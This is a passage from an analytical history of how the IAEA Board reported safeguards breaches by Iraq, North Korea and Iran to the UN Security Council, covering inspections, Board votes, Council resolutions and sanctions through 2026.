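Iraq's cooperation on nuclear matters did not bring relief from sanctions, which also depended on its other weapons programmes. In October 1997, while the Agency was reporting that it understood the nuclear programme, UNSCOM called Iraq's latest account of its weapons "incomplete" and the biological section the worst part, according to the Acronym Institute. That autumn, a dispute with Iraq kept the Agency's inspectors out for 23 days. After returning, they needed more than 40 inspections to restore the basis for monitoring, the UN (1997) reported.

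In 1998 Iraq refused to cooperate further, and UNSCOM decided to withdraw its staff. The Agency depended on UNSCOM for transport and other support, and it withdrew too on 16 December because it expected an attack. The United States and Britain then bombed Iraq. For almost four years afterwards, the Agency could make only annual visits under the old safeguards agreement, to check the seals on the remaining uranium. Mohamed ElBaradei, who had succeeded Blix as Director General, said in an IAEA statement that these visits could not "serve as a substitute" for the Council's inspections. Baute writes that officials in Washington and elsewhere, without inspectors' findings, relied on defectors' stories and worst-case readings of Iraqi purchases.

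Under threat of war, Iraq agreed in September 2002 to readmit inspectors. In Resolution 1441, adopted on 8 November, the Council demanded a full declaration within 30 days, immediate access and private interviews with scientists. Inspections resumed on 27 November. Two months later the Agency had carried out 139 inspections at 106 sites without finding evidence of banned nuclear work, and ElBaradei expected to be able to give the Council a credible assurance "within the next few months".

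ElBaradei reported again on 7 March 2003. The IAEA's *The Status of Nuclear Inspections in Iraq* put the total by then at 218 inspections at 141 sites. The Agency rejected two claims that had played a large part in the argument for war. It concluded that the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably for rockets, as Iraq maintained, not for centrifuges. It also established that the documents describing a purchase of uranium from Niger were not authentic. ElBaradei told the Council that inspectors had found no "plausible indication of the revival of a nuclear weapons programme".

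Questions about Iraq's chemical and biological weapons remained unresolved. In January 2003, the chief inspector for those weapons told the Council that about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent were unaccounted for and that Iraq had not convincingly shown that it had destroyed its anthrax, according to Scoop's *Security Council Briefed By Chief UN Weapons Experts On First 60 Days*.

### The invasion as a dispute about enforcement

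The American case for war relied on Iraq's record of disobedience as well as on claims about its weapons. *A Decade of Deception and Defiance* (Scoop, 2002), which the White House published in September 2002, accused Saddam Hussein of violating 16 Council resolutions. The Council had called Iraq's obstruction a "material breach" of the ceasefire resolution as early as resolution 707, and it used the term again in resolution 1441. The United States and Britain argued that such a breach revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, so they needed no new vote. France, Russia and others replied that only the Council could end the ceasefire, because the Council had imposed it. The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a further resolution but abandoned it for lack of support, and the invasion began on 20 March 2003.

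The governments agreed that Iraq had to disarm and cooperate, but not on who could decide that it had failed to do so or what should happen then. The Council could not settle this dispute, because the United States and the United Kingdom, which led the invasion, could veto any resolution against them. The veto, usually discussed as an obstacle to enforcement, here also protected states that enforced the Council's demands without its agreement.

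The inspectors were right about the nuclear programme. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein ended it in 1991, after the Gulf War. The Group found no concerted effort to restart it, and Iraq's ability to do so had steadily decayed. But the Group also reported that Saddam Hussein wanted to keep the scientists' expertise, and that senior Iraqis assumed he would resume the programme once sanctions ended. The Christian Science Monitor's *A final take on Iraqi WMD* describes how both sides in Washington found support in the report. President Bush stressed the intention and called Saddam Hussein "a real risk", while Democrats saw a threat that had been shrinking.

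### Did sanctions and inspections disarm Iraq?

The sanctions scholars Lopez and Cortright (2004) argued in *Foreign Affairs* that the UN had disarmed Iraq before the invasion, and that sanctions had made the inspections work. Iraq resisted permanent monitoring for two years, then accepted it in November 1993, hoping for relief from the embargo. Rolf Ekéus, who led UNSCOM until 1997, called sanctions the stick and their removal the carrot. Sanctions also deprived the government of money. By US estimates, Iraqi military spending fell from over $15 billion in 1989 to less than $1.4 billion a year in the 1990s. Smuggling and kickbacks still brought in about $10 billion between 1997 and 2002, most of which went to the army, the security services, palaces and bribes.

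The Survey Group's findings support part of this argument, since they show that Saddam Hussein put the lifting of sanctions ahead of his nuclear ambitions. They do not support the idea that sanctions ended the programme. Iraq began its crash effort to build a bomb after the embargo started, and stopped only after the war. More likely, military defeat halted the programme, inspectors exposed and dismantled what the bombing had missed, and sanctions then made rebuilding difficult. Sanctions must have mattered most between 1998 and 2002, when Iraq did not restart the programme even though no inspectors were there to deter it.

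Sanctions could work in this way only while they lasted. Lopez and Cortright point out that the Council agreed in May 2002 on narrower "smart" sanctions, aimed at weapons and related goods, which they think governments could have sustained. Kenneth Pollack, a former American official whom they quote, thought containment would soon have failed. The invasion made it impossible to know which view was right. The promise of relief was also less credible than Ekéus's description suggests, because the United States refused to ease sanctions in return for partial compliance. Iraq had little reason to reveal more if full disclosure on one weapon gained it nothing.

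Ordinary Iraqis suffered much of the harm. The embargo stopped nearly all oil exports for six years, until a UN programme in 1996 allowed Iraq to sell oil to buy food and other civilian goods. Lopez and Cortright accept that sanctions and war damage contributed to hundreds of thousands of preventable deaths among children. A letter in The Nation's *Killing Sanctions in Iraq* cites Cortright's own estimate of 350,000 deaths among children under five and attacks it for leaving out older victims. Michael Rubin, in *Sanctions on Iraq*, objects that the often-repeated figure of a million deaths came from the Iraqi government. The hardship was real, but the higher totals are doubtful because household surveys after 2003 did not show the large rise in child deaths that earlier figures implied.

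A few years earlier, in *End UN Sanctions against Iraq*, Cortright and Lopez (1999) had called for the Council to suspend the embargo because its harms "far outweigh the current gains". This view is compatible with sanctions having worked until then. It fits less well with their later praise for containment right up to the invasion, although the Council had changed the sanctions by 2002. In 1999 nobody outside Iraq knew how little of the weapons programmes was left, which made it hard to judge whether the embargo was still justified.

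Iraq is weak evidence about the reporting procedure. Inspectors with sweeping powers and a united Council behind them dismantled a nuclear programme there and later judged correctly that nobody had revived it, but the case does not show that a report from the Board leads the Council to grant such powers. Canada's Governor warned the Board in September 1991 that the Council had agreed mainly because of Iraq's aggression, and that Iraq's defeat had given the inspectors an authority they might lack next time. The evidence in the Board's report also depended on the war. If Iraq had not invaded Kuwait, inspectors would probably have gone on checking the declared material at Tuwaitha, and the Board would have had no breach to report.

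## North Korea, 1992 to 2026: two reports to the Council and a nuclear arsenal

North Korea's case is a more direct test of the reporting procedure than Iraq's, because it did not begin with a war. Inspectors found the breach through ordinary safeguards work, and the Board reported it to the Council less than a year after the first inspection. The Board reported North Korea again in 2003, but the Council imposed no sanctions over the nuclear programme until October 2006, five days after North Korea announced that it had exploded a nuclear device.

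### Plutonium and waste that did not match

Most of the early programme was at Yongbyon, north of the capital, Pyongyang. North Korea began building a small 5-megawatt reactor there in 1979 and had it running by 1986, according to the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*. Around 1987 it started building a "Radiochemical Laboratory", a reprocessing plant for separating plutonium from spent fuel. Nobody outside the country knows when the weapons work began. The International Peace Institute (2010) reports that some experts date it to the 1970s and others considerably later.

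North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985. The treaty allowed it eighteen months to conclude a safeguards agreement, but it took more than six years. Findlay writes that many governments assumed the country had something to hide. The agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May North Korea declared its nuclear material. It showed inspectors some separated plutonium and waste, which it declared came from the same spent fuel and the same reprocessing operation.

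The inspectors could use chemistry to check this. Reprocessing leaves liquid waste containing traces of plutonium. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of the heavier kinds of plutonium it contains, so the separated plutonium and the traces in the waste from the same batch should have the same mix. The inspectors could also work out when the separation took place by measuring americium, an element that forms as one kind of plutonium decays. Reprocessing removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate.

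Inspectors made six visits between May 1992 and February 1993. The IAEA's *Application des garanties en République populaire démocratique de Corée* (2011) records that the plutonium and the waste they sampled came from different fuel or different operations. North Korea must therefore have separated more plutonium than it had declared. The samples could not show whether the undeclared amount was a few grams or enough for a bomb. To find out, inspectors needed to examine the rest of the waste.

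### The special inspection and the notice to withdraw

The Director General, Hans Blix, first tried to gain access to the waste without a confrontation. During the fourth inspection he telephoned the chief inspector at Yongbyon and told him to ask the North Koreans to declare two suspected waste sites. In December 1992 he requested "visits" to the sites, a word he chose because it sounded harmless. When this failed, he formally requested a special inspection on 9 February 1993. North Korea agreed to keep discussing the discrepancies but refused access to the sites.

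Blix reported the refusal to a closed meeting of the Board on 22 February, where members saw a member government's intelligence for the first time in the Agency's history. American satellite pictures showed a trench running from the reprocessing plant to an underground waste tank. North Korea's ambassador called them fakes. Findlay records that Brazil, China, India and Russia opposed ordering a special inspection, but on 25 February the Board adopted a resolution without a dissenting vote. The resolution called access to the sites "essential and urgent", the wording of paragraph 18 of the model agreement, and avoided the term "non-compliance".

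On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it would leave the NPT. Four days later it told Blix that the two sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. In a report circulated as the UN Security Council's *Note by the Secretary-General* (1993), Blix later told the Council that the Agency had offered to consider arrangements to protect any military secrets there. North Korea still refused the inspection. The demand for an inspection had provoked the notice of withdrawal nearly three weeks before the Board decided to report the case.

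Blix told the Board on 30 March that North Korea was in non-compliance and that the Agency could not verify that nuclear material had not gone into weapons. Hibbs (2011), in *Reporting to the Board of Governors*, points out that in every later case the Board, not the Director General, made this accusation. On 1 April the Board agreed with Blix by 28 votes to 2, with China and Libya against and India, Pakistan, Syria and Vietnam abstaining. It decided to report North Korea to the Council under Article XII.C of the Statute and Article 19 of the safeguards agreement, and Blix delivered the report on 6 April.

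The Council responded two days later with a presidential statement expressing concern. On 11 May it adopted resolution 825 by 13 votes to none, with China and Pakistan abstaining. It called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with its safeguards agreement, and asked Blix to continue talks with North Korea, but it set no deadline and threatened no penalty. China argued that the dispute was mainly between North Korea and the Agency, the United States and South Korea, and that they should settle it through dialogue. Findlay attributes the mild wording to Chinese opposition, which kept the Council from demanding compliance.

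North Korea used the Council's involvement as a reason to delay. Its atomic energy minister telexed Blix on 1 May that the draft resolution was a "great obstacle" to consultations, and on 17 May that the adopted text was interference in the country's internal affairs. On 11 June, after talks with the United States in New York, North Korea suspended its withdrawal for "as long as it considers it necessary". The withdrawal had been due to take effect the next day.

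The suspension kept the safeguards agreement in force but did not restore normal inspections. In August 1993 North Korea would let inspectors do little more than replace the tapes and batteries in their surveillance equipment. When an Agency team went to Pyongyang in September, its hosts would discuss only the Agency's "partiality" and demanded that it rescind its resolutions and call the responsible staff to account. In November the UN General Assembly voted 140 to 1 to urge North Korea to cooperate. A year after the September meeting, the Agency still had no access to the two sites and had held no further consultations (IAEA, 1994).

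### The crisis of 1994 and the Agreed Framework

In May 1994 North Korea began to unload the spent fuel from its reactor. Inspectors had asked to measure rods from known positions in the core, which would have shown whether the fuel had been there since 1986. If it had not, North Korea had removed an earlier load and might have extracted plutonium from it. On 30 May the Council urged North Korea to unload the fuel in a way that preserved this evidence. North Korea carried on and finished on 21 June. The reactor's history was much harder to reconstruct once the rods were out of their places.

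The Board resolved on 10 June that North Korea was continuing to widen its non-compliance. It suspended all the Agency's technical assistance except medical projects and took the case to the Council again. North Korea left the Agency three days later, but its safeguards agreement remained in force and inspectors stayed at Yongbyon. The suspension was one of the few penalties the Board has imposed itself, and North Korea's departure helps explain why the Board has been reluctant to impose others since.

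The United States then sought sanctions in the Council and drew up plans to bomb Yongbyon. North Korea warned that it would treat sanctions as an act of war. The former US president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang in mid-June and brought back an offer to freeze the programme in return for talks. The Council did not vote on the sanctions the United States had sought.

The talks produced the Agreed Framework, which the United States and North Korea signed on 21 October 1994. North Korea promised to stop operating its reactor and its fuel and reprocessing plants, stop building two much larger reactors, and eventually dismantle them all. In return it would receive two light-water reactors, which are less convenient for making weapons plutonium, and 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year until the first was ready. The two governments would also move towards normal relations. The Council had not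 negotiated the agreement, but it endorsed it in November by asking the Agency to monitor the freeze.

Agency inspectors lived at Yongbyon until December 2002. They watched the five frozen facilities and applied ordinary safeguards at four others. North Korea refused to let them take samples or make certain measurements, and it submitted no accounts for the frozen plants. The inspectors could confirm that the plants were idle, but could not investigate how they had been used before 1994.

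The Agency would investigate the missing plutonium later, but North Korea had to satisfy the Agency that its original declaration was complete before it received the key parts for the new reactors. ElBaradei, Blix's successor, criticised this sequence because it left North Korea in an "automatic state of noncompliance" with an agreement the Agency considered binding. The Agency held technical talks with North Korea until November 2001 but never resolved the discrepancy.

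### The collapse of the freeze and the second report

In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a secret programme to enrich uranium. North Korea later denied admitting this. The Agency had not discovered the programme, and its inspectors at Yongbyon could not have done so. The Board asked North Korea to help clear up the matter, and the United States and its partners stopped the oil deliveries.

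North Korea announced on 12 December that it was lifting the freeze, began breaking the Agency's seals on 21 December and had sent the inspectors home by the end of the month. On 10 January 2003 it told the Council that its withdrawal from the NPT would take effect the next day. It reasoned that only one day remained of the three months' notice it had given in March 1993 and later suspended.

No court or treaty body has ruled on this argument. The Board maintained that the safeguards agreement was still binding. ElBaradei was less certain. He told the Board in July 2003 that the Agency's responsibilities would remain unclear until the treaty's members decided whether North Korea still belonged, but they gave him no answer. If North Korea was still a member, its comprehensive agreement applied; otherwise, the Agency had only a 1977 agreement covering a research reactor.

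On 12 February 2003 the Board found North Korea in further non-compliance and again reported it to the Council. The vote was 31 to none, with Russia and Cuba abstaining. Russia called the report premature and counterproductive. China voted for the report in Vienna but opposed action in New York, where its diplomats argued that Council involvement would not help and that North Korea and the United States should talk directly. The Council discussed the case in a closed meeting on 9 April and could not agree even on a statement. The United States, which had invaded Iraq three weeks earlier, did not force a vote on penalties.

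North Korea had now expelled inspectors, restarted its reactor and left the treaty, and the Council had imposed no penalty. Diplomacy moved to the six-party talks, which began in August 2003 among the two Koreas, China, Japan, Russia and the United States. At the talks in September 2005, North Korea promised to abandon its weapons and return to the NPT in exchange for economic benefits and security assurances. On 9 October 2006 it announced its first nuclear test.

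### Sanctions after the tests

Five days later, the Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1718, its first to impose sanctions on North Korea under Chapter VII. The Council demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and give inspectors access to people, documents and sites beyond what ordinary safeguards require. This removed some of the doubt about North Korea's legal position, because a Chapter VII decision binds the country whether or not it is a party to the treaty.

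The Council tightened the sanctions over the next eleven years, always unanimously. The main steps were these:

| Resolution | What prompted it | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1718 (October 2006) | First nuclear test | Bans on heavy weapons, nuclear and missile goods and luxury goods; asset freezes |
| 1874 (June 2009) | Second nuclear test | Wider arms embargo; cargo inspections; a panel of experts to monitor the sanctions |
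| 2094 (March 2013) | Third nuclear test | Tighter limits on banking and bulk cash |
| 2270 (March 2016) | Fourth nuclear test and a rocket launch | Inspection of all cargo; first limits on coal and iron exports |
| 2321 (November 2016) | Fifth nuclear test | A yearly ceiling on coal exports |
| 2371 (August 2017) | Intercontinental missile tests | Full ban on exports of coal, iron, lead and seafood |
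| 2375 (September 2017) | Sixth nuclear test | Ban on textile exports; a ceiling on refined oil imports |
| 2397 (December 2017) | Another intercontinental missile test | Refined oil cut to 500,000 barrels a year; workers abroad to return within two years |

In each case the Council responded to an explosion or a launch, which other governments could detect from outside the country, and not to a report from the Board. The Agency has no means of detecting nuclear tests. Findlay notes that another body in Vienna, set up under the nuclear test-ban treaty, detected the 2006 explosion.

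The early sanctions had little effect on trade, because they mostly covered weapons and luxuries and because China, by far the largest trading partner, enforced them loosely. The measures of 2016 and 2017 covered most of what North Korea sold abroad. South Korea's trade agency estimated that the North's exports fell by about 86 per cent in 2018, to roughly $240 million. Imports fell by about a third. Later figures are harder to interpret, because North Korea closed its borders in January 2020 to keep out Covid-19 and the closure cut trade further.

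The UN panel of experts described ships transferring oil at sea to get round the ceiling. The government also found other income. In its last full report, in March 2024, the panel said it was investigating 58 suspected cyberattacks between 2017 and 2023, worth about $3 billion. Even so, the sanctions hurt enough that Kim Jong-un, the country's leader, bargained over them. At a summit with President Trump in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to close facilities at Yongbyon if the Council lifted most of the measures it had adopted since 2016. Trump thought the offer too small, and the meeting ended without an agreement.

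Inspectors have had only one more period of access, which also came from a negotiated deal. Under a six-party agreement of February 2007, North Korea shut down Yongbyon and let the Agency seal and monitor it. The agreement again left out any accounting for nuclear material. In April 2009 the Council condemned a North Korean rocket launch, and within days North Korea expelled the inspectors, who have not returned.

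### The end of the panel of experts

Agreement among the permanent members ended in May 2022, when China and Russia vetoed an American draft resolution that would have tightened the sanctions after new missile tests. The existing sanctions stayed in place, and the panel continued to report on violations. But the panel's mandate had to be renewed every year, so any permanent member could end it by vetoing the renewal.

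On 28 March 2024, Russia vetoed the panel's renewal. Thirteen members voted in favour and China abstained. Russia's ambassador argued that the panel had come to serve Western interests and relied on poor evidence, and that the sanctions should have an expiry date. Western governments pointed out that the panel had been looking into North Korean arms shipments to Russia for the war in Ukraine. The panel closed at the end of April. The sanctions have no expiry date, so the veto left them in force, but it stopped the UN's experts from documenting how states broke them.

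In October 2024 eleven governments, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team as a replacement outside the UN. It publishes reports on the same subjects, and no permanent member can veto its work. But its members are the United States and its allies or close partners, so Russia and China can dismiss its findings more easily than those of a panel that included their own nationals. UN members also have no duty to answer its questions.

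### What the Agency can see in 2026

Since 2009 the Agency has followed the programme from outside, mainly through satellite images. In November 2010 North Korea showed a new centrifuge plant at Yongbyon to a private American visitor, Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The Agency interviewed Hecker and included his account in its 2011 report. Hibbs heard objections in Vienna that the account was unverified information from a third party and might amount to hearsay.

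The Agency used similar methods for its August 2026 report. The Korea Times' *North Korea builds new Yongbyon uranium enrichment facility, IAEA says* (2026) describes how analysts compared state media photographs of a visit by Kim in June with satellite images of a two-storey building under construction at Yongbyon. They identified the building as the site's second enrichment plant, with room for up to 28 cascades, the linked groups of centrifuges that enrich uranium in stages. The Agency also saw signs that an annex at Kangson, an enrichment site near Pyongyang, had been operating since January.

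In November the Director General, Rafael Grossi, told the Board that North Korea had taken about six weeks to finish the outside of another extension, to the original Yongbyon plant. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) also mentions a third suspected enrichment site, at Kusong. Kim's sister, Kim Yo-jong, called the country's nuclear status "absolute".

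From outside, the Agency can describe buildings better than it can measure output. Grossi said in Seoul in April that any increase in production was "not easy to calculate" without a visit, according to Euronews (2026). The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *New enrichment facility in North Korea* (2026) reports an estimate by VERTIC, a verification research group in London, that the plants at Yongbyon and Kangson could now make about 375 kg of weapon-grade uranium a year. For planning purposes, the Agency treats 25 kg of uranium-235, the isotope that bombs need, as roughly enough for one weapon. On that basis, the plants could produce enough uranium for about thirteen bombs a year at full capacity.

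Plutonium now adds much less. In its August report, the Agency also found signs that North Korea had completed a round of reprocessing, according to Financial News (2026). The Institute for Science and International Security's *Imagery Update of Activities at North Korea’s Yongbyon Site* (2025) put the yield of the 2025 round at four to six kilograms, less than the eight kilograms the Agency counts as enough for one weapon.

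### A failure of the Council, or a successful bargain?

On one reading, the procedure worked until the case reached the Security Council, and then failed. The Board reported North Korea twice, by large majorities, but the first sanctions came thirteen years after the first report. China's resistance in 1993 showed North Korea that a report need not bring any penalty, and the Council's failure to respond in 2003 confirmed this as North Korea was leaving the treaty. By the time the Council acted, North Korea already had nuclear weapons, and persuading a government to give up weapons is much harder than persuading it not to build them.

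Defenders of the Agreed Framework answer that it limited North Korea's plutonium production in the years between the two reports. The 5-megawatt reactor could make about six kilograms of plutonium a year, so keeping it idle for eight years prevented the production of up to about 50 kg, enough for some six bombs by the Agency's measure. The fuel unloaded in 1994 held another 25 to 30 kg, which stayed under seal until December 2002. The two larger reactors, which North Korea never finished, mattered most. In 2002 the US Central Intelligence Agency estimated that together they would have produced about 275 kg a year.

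The last figure is the least certain, because North Korea went through famine and economic collapse in the mid-1990s and might not have completed the large reactors anyway. The freeze covered only plutonium. Findlay recounts evidence from the Agency's 2011 report that Libya had received a cylinder of North Korean uranium hexafluoride, the gas that centrifuges enrich. This suggested that North Korea had an undeclared plant to make the gas before 2001, while inspectors were watching the idle reactor. Uranium has since become the larger part of its production.

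Still, the 1994 deal probably achieved more than the Council could have. China was unlikely to accept sanctions then, and North Korea had threatened war over them. The push for sanctions may also have helped bring about the deal, since Carter visited while the United States was seeking votes for them. If so, the 1993 report was useful because it gave the United States a case to take to the Council, even though the Council never imposed a penalty.

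What happened in 2003 is harder to defend. The freeze had ended, and neither sanctions nor a new agreement replaced it. China and Russia opposed pressure through the Council, while the United States was unwilling to restore the old bargain and had a war to fight in Iraq. Sanctions as heavy as those of 2017 might have had more effect in 2003, when North Korea had not yet tested a bomb, but only if China had enforced them, and that year China would not even agree to a statement.

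## Iran from 2002 to 2015: a delayed report, UN sanctions and a negotiated deal

Iran's case followed the five steps in their intended order, but slowly. The public learned of its secret nuclear work in 2002. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in 2005 and reported it to the Council in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions in stages until 2010. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits on its programme. Governments and scholars still disagree about how much the Council's measures contributed to that outcome.

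### What Iran had not declared

On 14 August 2002 an Iranian opposition group announced in Washington that Iran was building secret nuclear plants at Natanz and Arak. Findlay notes that several governments had told the Agency about possible undeclared work since the early 1990s, but the group's allegations were specific and public, so the Agency could act on them. ElBaradei, then Director General, asked to visit, but Iran put off the trip from October until February 2003. At Natanz he saw a pilot plant for enriching uranium, with more than 100 of about 1,000 planned centrifuge casings in place. Iran was building a second plant next to it for over 50,000 centrifuges.

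Neither site clearly put Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations. Iran's arrangements with the Agency did not require it to describe a new plant until 180 days before nuclear material was due to enter. The Agency had asked states since 1992 to give notice as soon as they decided to build, and Iran was the last to agree, on 26 February 2003. The plant at Arak was to make heavy water, which some reactors need, and safeguards agreements do not require states to declare such plants.

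The breaches involved fairly small amounts of material. ElBaradei's first written report to the Board, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003), revealed that Iran had imported 1,800 kg of natural uranium compounds in 1991 without reporting them. The Arms Control Association reports that a US official identified China as the supplier. Iran replied that the shipment was below one "effective kilogram", a unit that weights nuclear material by how useful it is. Natural uranium counts for one ten-thousandth of its weight, so the shipment came to about 0.13 effective kilograms. The Agency answered that Iran had misread its agreement, because the threshold decides only whether a state must announce an import in advance, and Iran had to report uranium of this purity in any quantity.

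Inspectors then found that one gas cylinder from the shipment was lighter than Iran had declared. Iranian officials blamed leaking valves for the missing 1.9 kg. They also said that Iran had developed its centrifuges through simulation, without testing them on uranium. Inspectors wanted to take dust samples at the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that had made centrifuge parts, but could not until August. The samples contained particles of enriched uranium that matched nothing in Iran's declared stock. In October Iran admitted that it had used the missing gas to test centrifuges at the workshop. It attributed the particles to contaminated imported parts. The non-proliferation researcher Langenbach writes that by 2005 the Agency's analysis tended to support this explanation for most of the highly enriched particles.

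The IAEA's November 2003 report set out the full list of breaches. Iran had worked on centrifuges for 18 years and on laser enrichment for 12. It had separated a little plutonium, and had written off some of the uranium used in secret experiments as processing losses. Most of the breaches involved limited quantities, but they concerned "the most sensitive aspects of the nuclear fuel cycle". The Agency also reported "no evidence" so far of a link to a nuclear weapons programme, which angered Washington. Findlay gives John Carlson's explanation that by "evidence" ElBaradei meant "proof". In December 2015 the Agency concluded that Iran had in fact run a coordinated effort relevant to a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003.

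### Why the Board waited

The Board therefore had most of the evidence it needed in November 2003, but it did not find Iran in non-compliance for another 22 months. The United States had pressed for a finding since June. John Bolton, then the senior American official for arms control, wrote in his memoirs that he doubted the Council would act but wanted to "check the IAEA/UN box" before doing whatever else might be necessary. The United States had invaded Iraq in March, and other governments feared that a finding on Iran could be the first step towards another war.

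ElBaradei shared this fear and also worried that Iran would follow North Korea out of the NPT. He wrote "breach" instead of "non-compliance" to avoid committing the Board. Olli Heinonen, who later headed the Department of Safeguards, told Findlay that some member states had also pressed the Secretariat to leave the word out. The Board copied ElBaradei's terms in its resolution of 26 November.

France, Germany and the United Kingdom were meanwhile negotiating with Iran. On 21 October 2003 their foreign ministers agreed a joint declaration in Tehran, under which Iran would voluntarily suspend enrichment and reprocessing, sign the Additional Protocol and act as if it were already in force. In return, the ministers took the view that the Board could resolve the matter without going to the Council. Jenkins, who represented Britain on the Board at the time, writes in his Arms Control Association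 article that the failure to make a finding that November was "a conscious political decision" and that almost all members were content with it.

The Tehran declaration lasted less than a year. It had left the Agency to define what "suspension" covered, and in June 2004, after a critical Board resolution, Iran resumed making and testing centrifuges. The Paris Agreement of November 2004 defined the suspension carefully. The Europeans again promised not to support a report to the Council as long as the suspension lasted, and the two sides began to negotiate a permanent settlement. The Europeans wanted Iran to give up enrichment for good. In March 2005 Iran offered to begin with about 3,000 centrifuges under close inspection, but the Europeans refused.

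On 1 August 2005, four days before the Europeans presented their own proposal, Iran told the Agency that it would restart its plant at Esfahan, which turns uranium ore concentrate into the gas that centrifuges enrich. Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, a hardliner, had won the presidency in June.

The delay had some benefits. Iran did little enrichment during those two years, and inspectors used the wider access of the Additional Protocol to uncover much of the programme's history. But Hassan Rouhani, Iran's chief negotiator until 2005, later said Iran had used the talks to finish the Esfahan plant. Iran also learned that it could postpone a report by offering a suspension whenever a Board meeting approached.

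### The finding and the report

The European governments' first draft in September 2005 would have sent the case to the Council at once. Russia and China argued that the Agency could resolve it alone, so the drafters removed the referral to gain support. On 24 September the Board found Iran in non-compliance by 22 votes to 1, with 12 abstentions. According to leaked accounts in the Acronym Institute's *IAEA Resolution on Iran's 'non compliance' with NPT safeguards* (2005), only Venezuela voted against, and Brazil, China, Pakistan, Russia and South Africa were among those abstaining. India voted in favour, which upset Iran. Jenkins believes that ElBaradei's private lobbying against the finding may have lost it votes, but Findlay thinks Iran's own diplomacy and solidarity among developing countries mattered more.

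In its resolution of 24 September 2005, the IAEA Board based its finding of non-compliance on the breaches described in the November 2003 report, and acknowledged "good progress" in correcting them. The new development was Iran's restart at Esfahan, which broke only a suspension that the same resolution called a "voluntary, non legally binding" measure. The Board was using the earlier breaches to respond to a restart that Iran's safeguards agreement allowed.

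The Board put off deciding the "timing and content" of its report to the Council. In November it waited again while Russia proposed to enrich uranium for Iran on Russian soil. Iran turned down the plan, and in January 2006 it began to remove the Agency's seals at Natanz. At the end of that month, the foreign ministers of the Council's five permanent members and Germany agreed in London that the Board should report the case.

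The Board voted to do so on 4 February 2006 by 27 to 3, with 5 abstentions. Iran Watch's *IAEA* (2006) shows that Brazil, China, Russia, Sri Lanka and Yemen, which had all abstained in September, voted in favour. Cuba, Syria and Venezuela voted against. The resolution did not use the word "non-compliance" or cite the relevant article of the Statute. DW noted that it also put off any Council action for at least a month. Russia was "satisfied" with this, according to Dawn's *West, Russia hail IAEA resolution* (2006).

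Iran immediately stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Inspectors could still visit the declared plants, but they lost much of the access they had used to search for undeclared ones.

### Iran's legal case and the answers to it

Iran's foreign minister called the 2005 finding "illegal, illogical and politically motivated". The Iranian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2005) stressed that the Board had split and took this as a sign of pressure by a few powers. Board votes on such matters were rare, but the Statute requires only a majority.

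Iran's diplomats also objected to the Board's decision on more technical grounds, arguing that the Board acts on reports of non-compliance and that the Secretariat had never used that word about Iran. ElBaradei's caution made this argument possible, but it is not a strong one, because the Agency's lawyers had advised that "breach", "failure to comply" and "non-compliance" meant the same thing.

Iran also objected that the condition for a report in its safeguards agreement had not been met, because the Agency continued to confirm that Iran had not diverted any declared nuclear material. But the Board had relied on the Statute, not on that condition. The Agency's confirmation also covered only declared material, while the case was about material that Iran had hidden. Iran added that it had since corrected its failures, but the Statute does not exempt breaches that have been corrected.

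Iran had a stronger case on enrichment, which safeguards allow and which it had suspended only voluntarily. Russia and many developing countries agreed that it had a right to peaceful nuclear technology, even when they did not support it in the vote. Western governments answered that the Council could demand more than the Agency could. Britain's ambassador to the UN, Jones Parry (2006), argued in *Adoption of Security Council Resolution 1737 on Iran* that the Council's first resolution had made the suspension mandatory. Iran replied that its programme threatened nobody, and none of the six resolutions expressly called it a threat to the peace. But the Council acted under Chapter VII, whose measures presuppose such a threat.

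The finding and the report have a fairly strong legal basis. The demand that Iran stop enriching uranium depended entirely on the Council's authority, and Iran never accepted it.

### Six resolutions in four years

The Council began with a presidential statement in March 2006. In June the five permanent members and Germany offered Iran trade and nuclear cooperation if it suspended enrichment. When Iran did not accept, the Council started passing resolutions.

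| Resolution | Vote | Main demand | Main penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1696 (July 2006) | 14 to 1 | Suspend enrichment and reprocessing by 31 August | None yet; threat of sanctions |
| 1737 (December 2006) | Unanimous | The same, plus a halt to heavy-water projects | Ban on supplying nuclear and missile goods; asset freezes |
| 1747 (March 2007) | Unanimous | The same, within 60 days | Ban on Iranian arms exports; freeze on a state bank's assets |
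| 1803 (March 2008) | 14 to 0, 1 abstention | The same, within 90 days | Travel bans; wider limits on dual-use goods; some cargo inspections |
| 1835 (September 2008) | Unanimous | The same, without delay | None new |
| 1929 (June 2010) | 12 to 2, 1 abstention | The same, plus no tests of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons | Ban on heavy weapons sales to Iran; wider asset freezes and cargo inspections |

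*Resolution 1737* (2006) also created a committee to oversee the sanctions. All fifteen Security Council members sat on it and decided by consensus, so any of them could keep a company off the list of targets. The committee collected governments' reports on how they were applying the sanctions and ruled on exemptions. The Agency also had to report to the committee, and could give Iran technical help only for humanitarian purposes such as food, medicine and safety. Resolution 1929 added a panel of experts to investigate violations.

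Russia and China agreed to each resolution only after the drafters had weakened it. RFE/RL reported that the United States and the Europeans had wanted resolution 1696 to impose sanctions automatically if Iran missed the deadline. JURIST's *UN Security Council adopts weakened Iran resolution* (2006) records that Russia and China insisted on a text that required further discussion first. Because the United States had used earlier resolutions to justify invading Iraq, both governments also insisted that the sanctions rest on Article 41 of the Charter, which covers only measures short of force.

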